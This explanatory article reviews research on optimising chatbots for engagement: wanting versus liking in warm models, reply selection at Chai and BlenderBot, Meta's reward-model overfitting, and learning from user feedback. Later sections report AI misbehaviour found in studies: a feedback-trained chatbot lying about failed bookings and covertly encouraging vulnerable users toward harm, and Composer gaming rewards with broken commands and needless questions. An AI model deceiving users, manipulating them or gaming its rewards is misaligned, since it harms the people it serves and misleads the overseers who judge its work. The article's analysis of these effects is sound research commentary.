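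OpenAI now tests for sycophancy before release and says that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when the A/B test looks good. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that "less time in the product" is often a sign that ChatGPT worked, and it added reminders during long sessions to take a break.

The company still cares how many people return. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This goal is compatible with the August statement, but short, useful visits and visits encouraged by flattery both count toward it.

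### Wanting more and liking it less

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience and wanting to have it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more strongly while enjoying it less. If chatbots had this effect, continued use would be a poor guide to whether people still benefited from them.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, designed a trial to look for this. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and personal. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and showed interest in the user as a friend might. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions and asked them to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

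The table compares people who had the warmer versions with people who had the colder ones. Differences are in points on a 0-to-100 scale unless the table gives another unit.

| Measure | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
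| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The warmer models lost most of their initial advantage in engagement, while sadness at the end of conversations grew. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between wanting and liking. A one-session test would have overstated the long-term appeal of warmth by almost a factor of three.

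The separation between wanting and liking was modest, though. Ratings of how engaging the warmer models were fell by only 0.17 points per session, or about three points over the month. The gap between the warmer and colder models narrowed in large part because people came to find the colder ones more engaging. In the twentieth session, the warmer models were still more engaging on average.

The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell:

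| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell or stayed flat | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% of people who wanted the model more but liked it less have been described as showing signs of dependency. But wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%, so about 28% would be in that group even if liking and wanting were unrelated. The actual share is lower, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together.

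The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warmer model instead of a colder one, about one more showed rising wanting and falling liking. The evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.025, one-sided).

The topic of conversation, which the researchers also assigned at random, gave the clearest sign of people wanting more of something that served them worse. People who discussed personal and emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed British politics (by 8.6 points) and had a stronger intention to seek AI companionship (by 7.5 points). Yet they rated it 4.3 points less helpful, and their emotional health was slightly worse after four weeks, by 0.06 standard deviations. Part of the difference in reliance may come from the questions, which asked about things like wanting to discuss problems with the AI, a more natural wish after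 talking about feelings than after debating policy.

The trial can't show whether any of this affects return visits, because participants followed a set schedule. In one test of behaviour, they could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study. Overall, 44% did, with no significant difference between the warmer and colder models.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Each was randomly assigned a type of task and either text or one of two voice personalities. The heaviest users became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and socialised less with other people.

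The researchers didn't assign how long people used ChatGPT, so heavy use may not have caused the decline in socialising. People who socialised less at the start also later used it slightly more. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.22, so time spent accounts for less than 5% of the variation. Another 1,558 people joined the study but didn't complete it, and those who stayed may have reacted differently to the chatbot from those who left.

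*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of companions predicts lower well-being, through less contact with people. Random assignment is particularly important here because loneliness could lead people to use a companion as well as result from using one.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health, although a trial this small could easily miss an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

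*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that word games were more habit-forming than a chatbot, measured by how much people still used each one four weeks after the study. Companions are therefore not always unusually hard to give up. Habit alone is also weak evidence of harm, since few people would conclude that the word games had served their players badly.

### Maybe the users are right

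The simplest explanation for continued use is that people enjoy the product or find it helpful. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the most common pattern was for liking and wanting to rise together. The warmer models also put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, though this benefit shrank over the month.

People who use a chatbot for entertainment may only want to enjoy themselves. A month of chatting that leaves someone's depression score unchanged isn't a failure if they had a good time, just as a novel doesn't have to improve its reader's mental health. A lack of improvement in well-being counts more against a product that people use for emotional support.

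Outsiders can also misjudge what a product means to its users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, some people said they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI's staff had disagreed about companionship years earlier, when Replika used the company's technology. Some thought it too risky for vulnerable people, while others argued that adults should be free to choose it. The company later let users pick a personality for ChatGPT, including a friendly one.

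A person can also benefit from a chatbot while depending on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. It isn't obvious that these people would be better off without the chatbot, especially if the alternative is being alone.

The strength of this defence depends on why people stay. It doesn't work for Bing's bug, because nobody wants bad search results. It is also weak for the "one more thing" hook, which kept people talking without making the conversation more enjoyable, and which they rated as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

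Flattery is the hardest case because people like it, but many may not realise they are getting it. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Someone who returns for what they take to be an impartial opinion might choose differently if they knew the model would have taken their side anyway.

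## What happens when a model is trained to keep people talking?

Conversations usually get longer, but not always because the replies are better. At Chai, choosing the replies that users were most likely to answer made conversations about 50% longer. When researchers tried the same signal on BlenderBot, raters did not prefer the chosen replies to ordinary ones, and the chosen replies were more often controversial. Meta tested similar signals for its AI characters and decided not to train directly on them.

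### Comparing models and searching for replies

The nine variants in the role-playing game differed in size, data and training method, but nobody had trained any of them to make players continue. A variant could win through a trick only if its training had happened to produce one. Training on the signal makes tricks much more likely, because the procedure tries a huge number of replies and reinforces the ones that score highest, whatever the reason.

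For example, Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's assistant would get a heart emoji from users. They first scored ten versions of the assistant that nobody had optimised for hearts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the heart rates in live tests. They then used the reward model in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a chatbot to give more of the replies that score well.

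The more strongly optimised version got 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the assistant asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, it answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting.

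The reward model still predicted hearts accurately, but hearts had become a worse guide to whether a reply was helpful. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. That correlation doesn't show that getting more hearts from the same users will bring them back. The paper doesn't report retention for the optimised versions, and an assistant that keeps saying goodbye could well lower it.

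How far a signal can change the replies depends on the method. The gentlest one is to draw several replies from an unchanged model and send the one with the highest score. If a share p of the model's replies contain some trick, and each of N draws is independent, the share of sent replies containing it can't exceed

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a trick appears in 1% of a model's replies, selecting one reply from every four sampled can raise its share to at most 3.9%, and selecting one from every twenty can raise it to at most 18.2%. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each round of training can make the trick more common in the replies that the next round selects from. Developers usually slow this down by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

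### How Chai chose its replies

Irvine and colleagues used the gentler method. They started with records of past conversations and labelled each of the chatbot's replies according to how many user messages came after it. In a conversation with T replies, the label for reply i is

yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ T − K, and yᵢ = 0 if i > T − K.

A reply counts as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K = 1, only the last reply is labeled 0 (not engaging). The paper's formula gives one reply both labels, so this definition follows the explanation in its text. K = 2 worked best, but the paper has a placeholder where the size of the improvement should be.

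The researchers then trained GPT-2, a small language model, to predict the label from a reply and the conversation before it. In the app, GPT-2 chose among four replies from the chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels.

With 12 million training rows, each consisting of one reply and the conversation before it, this made conversations 50.9 ± 1.7% longer than sending a single unscored reply. (The paper's text mentions 24 million rows for a 50% gain, so the exact amount of data is uncertain.)

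The labels are crude, since the last reply gets a 0 even if the user left to catch a bus. But departures like that don't depend on what the chatbot wrote, so they mostly add noise, which averages out with enough data. That may be why the gains kept growing as the researchers added more rows.

Chai Research runs the app, and its paper treats longer conversations as a success in themselves. The results don't show how the chosen replies differed from the rejected ones, so readers can't tell whether people stayed because the stories were better or because more replies ended with a question. In Chai's thirty-day test, choosing replies this way produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention.

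### Which replies get an answer

Pang and colleagues looked at what kind of replies the signal selects. They used 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot sent to the public between August 2022 and January 2023. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict the user's reaction, drew 20 candidate replies from a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot model, and kept the one the classifier scored highest.

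Some signals counted any reply from the user, while others counted only long replies or replies that an emotion classifier labelled as joyful. The team also tried to predict how many more messages the user would send, but couldn't train a classifier that worked.

Five crowdworkers compared each chosen reply with the ordinary model's reply to the same conversation, and the majority decided. The preference in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 judged whether replies were controversial, were unfriendly or asked for information. It agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time on these questions but much less often on which of two replies was better, so they paid people to judge that.

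| Reply sent | Preference (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Most probable of 20 | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% |
| Most likely to get any answer | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Most likely to get an answer of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Most likely to get a joyful answer of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

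Choosing replies likely to get any answer did not increase preference, and it made the replies more controversial and less friendly. Pang and colleagues suggest that these replies may provoke the user into answering one more time. Choosing replies likely to get a joyful answer gave much better results for preference, controversy and friendliness.

The study doesn't give error margins for the behaviours. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests GPT-3.5 judged 200 replies per method. If so, the 95% interval for the rise in controversial replies, from 17.0% to 24.5%, runs from −0.4 to +15.4 points, and the rise in unfriendly replies is even less certain. The gap of 16 ± 7 points between the "any answer" and "joyful answer" signals is clear, so the choice of signal mattered, although chance could barely explain why one of them did worse than the ordinary model.

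Provocation may also have been more effective at keeping BlenderBot's users talking than it would be elsewhere. Xu and colleagues found that many of these users were hostile or tried to trick the chatbot, and such people may be especially willing to answer a rude message. A classifier trained on a companion app's conversations might learn something different.

These results don't contradict Chai's. The crowdworkers judged single replies in other people's conversations, and no real users talked to the new versions, so the study can't show whether conversations would have become longer. Users can be more likely to respond to a reply even if a neutral reader finds it no better.

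Selecting for joy has its own risks, because flattery also makes people happy. GPT-3.5 classified 22.5% of these replies as insincere, compared with 20.0% for the ordinary model, but that difference is well within the margin of error. Pang and colleagues also point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice.

### Why Meta doesn't train directly on user signals

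Nie and colleagues trained one model to predict whether a user would continue and another to predict a thumbs-up. They concluded that neither was suitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and gave four reasons:

- Users often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, but do give one to the final answer. The predictor therefore favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor rewards flattery.
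- The ratio of positive to negative labels depends on what people are doing. A predictor can get good results by telling romantic role-play from image requests, without judging the reply at all.
- The predictors rely too much on how satisfied the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

The first two problems come from how people use the thumbs-up button. A model that predicts whether a conversation will continue would probably have nearly the opposite of the second problem. It would give low scores to a polite goodbye and high scores to anything that gives the user a reason to write back, such as the "one more thing" hook in some companion apps.

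The last two shouldn't matter much when the candidates are all replies to the same message, because the activity and the user's mood are the same for each. They matter more when a team selects examples from many different conversations. Meta still uses the two predictors to select examples this way. For each of many user prompts, it generates several replies, ranks them, and adds the best one to the next model's training data if its score is above a threshold. If romantic role-play gets higher scores whatever the reply, more of it could pass the threshold.

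Meta ran into a similar problem with its preference model, which predicts which reply annotators would choose. The team picked prompts with low average scores, expecting them to be difficult, but got four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. The team now picks prompts whose replies vary most in score.

The paper doesn't report a live test of a model trained directly on the continuation predictor. Nie and colleagues say that the failure of version 12 also influenced their decision, but they don't say what part, if any, the user signals played in it.

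Meta still trains its AI characters to keep people talking, but less directly, by relying on annotators to pick the more engaging of two replies.

### What went wrong with version 12

Before each release, Meta's preference model compares the new version's replies with the old version's. The table shows how often the new version won, and how engagement then changed in the live test. "User prompts" come from the public and "internal prompts" from people testing the product for Meta. (One caption in the paper describes the two columns of wins as two separate reward models, while the text describes one model and two kinds of prompt.)

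| Version | Wins on user prompts | Wins on internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

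Version 12 had the highest win rate on user prompts but the worst result for depth. Nie and colleagues explain this as overfitting. A reward model is most reliable for replies like those it learned from, and reinforcement learning had pushed version 12's replies too far from them. The low win rate on internal prompts was a warning sign, because a real improvement should have raised it too.

The correlation between wins on user prompts and gains in breadth is 0.85 without version 12 and 0.50 with it. The reward model was therefore a good guide until the team optimised a little too hard, which they could not have detected from its score alone.

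In response, the team tries to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and treats a large gap between the two kinds of prompt as a warning. It also tracks features such as length, emojis and stock phrases to check whether the selection process favours a style rather than better content.

The 65% limit doesn't fit the results very well. It would have blocked versions 11 and 14, which had the two largest gains in breadth. According to the paper, versions 13 to 15 stayed within the new limits, but version 14 won 68.1% of its comparisons on user prompts. Elsewhere the paper gives the limit as 70%, which version 14 meets.

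The gap between the two win rates would have been a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. But with only one clear failure in eight releases, almost any rule written afterwards will fit, and a team would need more failures to know which rule to trust.

The paper also mentions version 12's "aggressive emoji usage". In its full results, 16.7% of that version's replies contain emojis, compared with 20.2% for version 10, which raised both breadth and depth. Emojis are therefore an unconvincing explanation, unless the problem was the number of emojis per reply.

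Training for engagement had mixed effects on other abilities. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. But the share of problems solved on a basic programming test also fell, from 86.0% for the original Llama model to 66.6% for version 7 and 55.8% for version 14. Few people ask a fictional character to write code, and training on casual chat for any purpose might have caused some of the loss.

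### Manipulating the few people it works on

A more serious concern is that training may teach a model to influence the users themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, the chatbot talked to these users, another language model gave thumbs up or down on the users' behalf, and training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

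The chatbot started with ordinary safety training and behaved well in most situations. Within a few rounds of training, it had learned to do harmful things that got good ratings. It encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or commit theft, and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure, it said the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them this encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the background didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

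An ordinary A/B test would have trouble detecting this manipulation. Suppose it raises the continue rate from 70% to 95% for 2% of users. If everyone has the same number of episodes, the overall rate rises by 0.5 percentage points. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 127,000 episodes per variant, and even then it would look like an improvement.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests. The second, having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, often helped. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead started talking people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad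 weather.

Nobody has shown this with real users, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long. Training over ten exchanges was too unstable to produce much more harm, so the study provides little evidence about a chatbot that slowly gains influence over weeks.

The closest real case is the GPT-4o update. OpenAI thinks training on thumbs-up ratings was one of the changes that led to the model's flattery. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, says that models learn to confuse emotional support with agreement when labels reward affirmation. This behaviour is milder than that in the simulations, but it doesn't require a special group of vulnerable users.

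### Putting limits on the search

One way to reduce these risks is to stop gains on one measure from offsetting losses on another. Han and colleagues optimised a weighted combination of helpfulness, safety and hearts, so enough extra hearts could make up for less helpful replies. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness. The assistant could then say "bye" when a user wants to leave, but would gain nothing by repeating it.

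Slingshot already has a rule like this for its mental-health chatbot. It drops candidate instructions that do worse on safety or flattery before it compares retention. According to *SAGE*, AI agents write the candidates after searching conversations with the current version for patterns linked to people coming back. Clinical reviewers then check the candidates before a live test of about 48 hours.

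This search is also small enough for people to read all 19 sets of instructions, whereas the training in Han and colleagues' experiment took around 10,000 steps. But such a rule blocks only the problems its tests can detect. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, standard tests for flattery and toxicity often found nothing unusual in manipulative models.

### Learning from what users write

A continuation label treats "thanks, that's perfect" and "no, that's wrong again" the same way. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat's conversations with ChatGPT. These are the results with first messages left out:

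| Follow-up message | Share |
|---|---|
| New request | 55.4% |
| Another attempt at the same request, with feedback | 36.4% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 6.5% |
| Praise | 1.7% |

About 43% of follow-up messages were attempts to get a better answer to the same request. The true share may be higher, because the researchers counted a request as new if the user had substantially reworded it. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were further attempts that included feedback. Training an assistant like this one to prolong conversations would often reward answers that people were trying to fix.

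Jin and colleagues instead used what users said in their feedback. When a user complained or asked for changes, a model revised its earlier reply, and they trained it to prefer the revision to the original. With bad revisions filtered out, this training raised the model's win rate against ChatGPT's original replies by 23.4 points. Without filtering, the gain was only 2.5 points, so raw user feedback is not much use on its own.

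Most of this evidence comes from another language model, OpenAI's o3, which judged the replies. Ten people also compared 50 replies each and preferred the trained model to the original 73% of the time. Neither test shows whether users would come back more often.

The method also gives the model a summary of each user's preferences, drawn from past conversations, which helps it adapt to people who like short answers or plenty of statistics. But the chatbot in the manipulation experiments also relied on background information to recognise vulnerable users. A company that personalises replies this way therefore needs to check how the replies differ between users, as well as their average quality.

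Cursor, which makes a coding assistant called Composer, learns from live use much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes giving new versions of the model to users and turning their responses into rewards. daily.dev's summary reports that edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

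Composer also learned tricks, producing broken commands to avoid negative rewards and asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits. Meta's thumbs-up predictor had the opposite problem of undervaluing useful questions. In both cases, the reward depended on when the user reacted, not just on whether the question was useful.

Cursor can release a new version every five hours, so it can correct a trick quickly. But nearly five versions can go out before anyone knows whether users of the first came back the next day.
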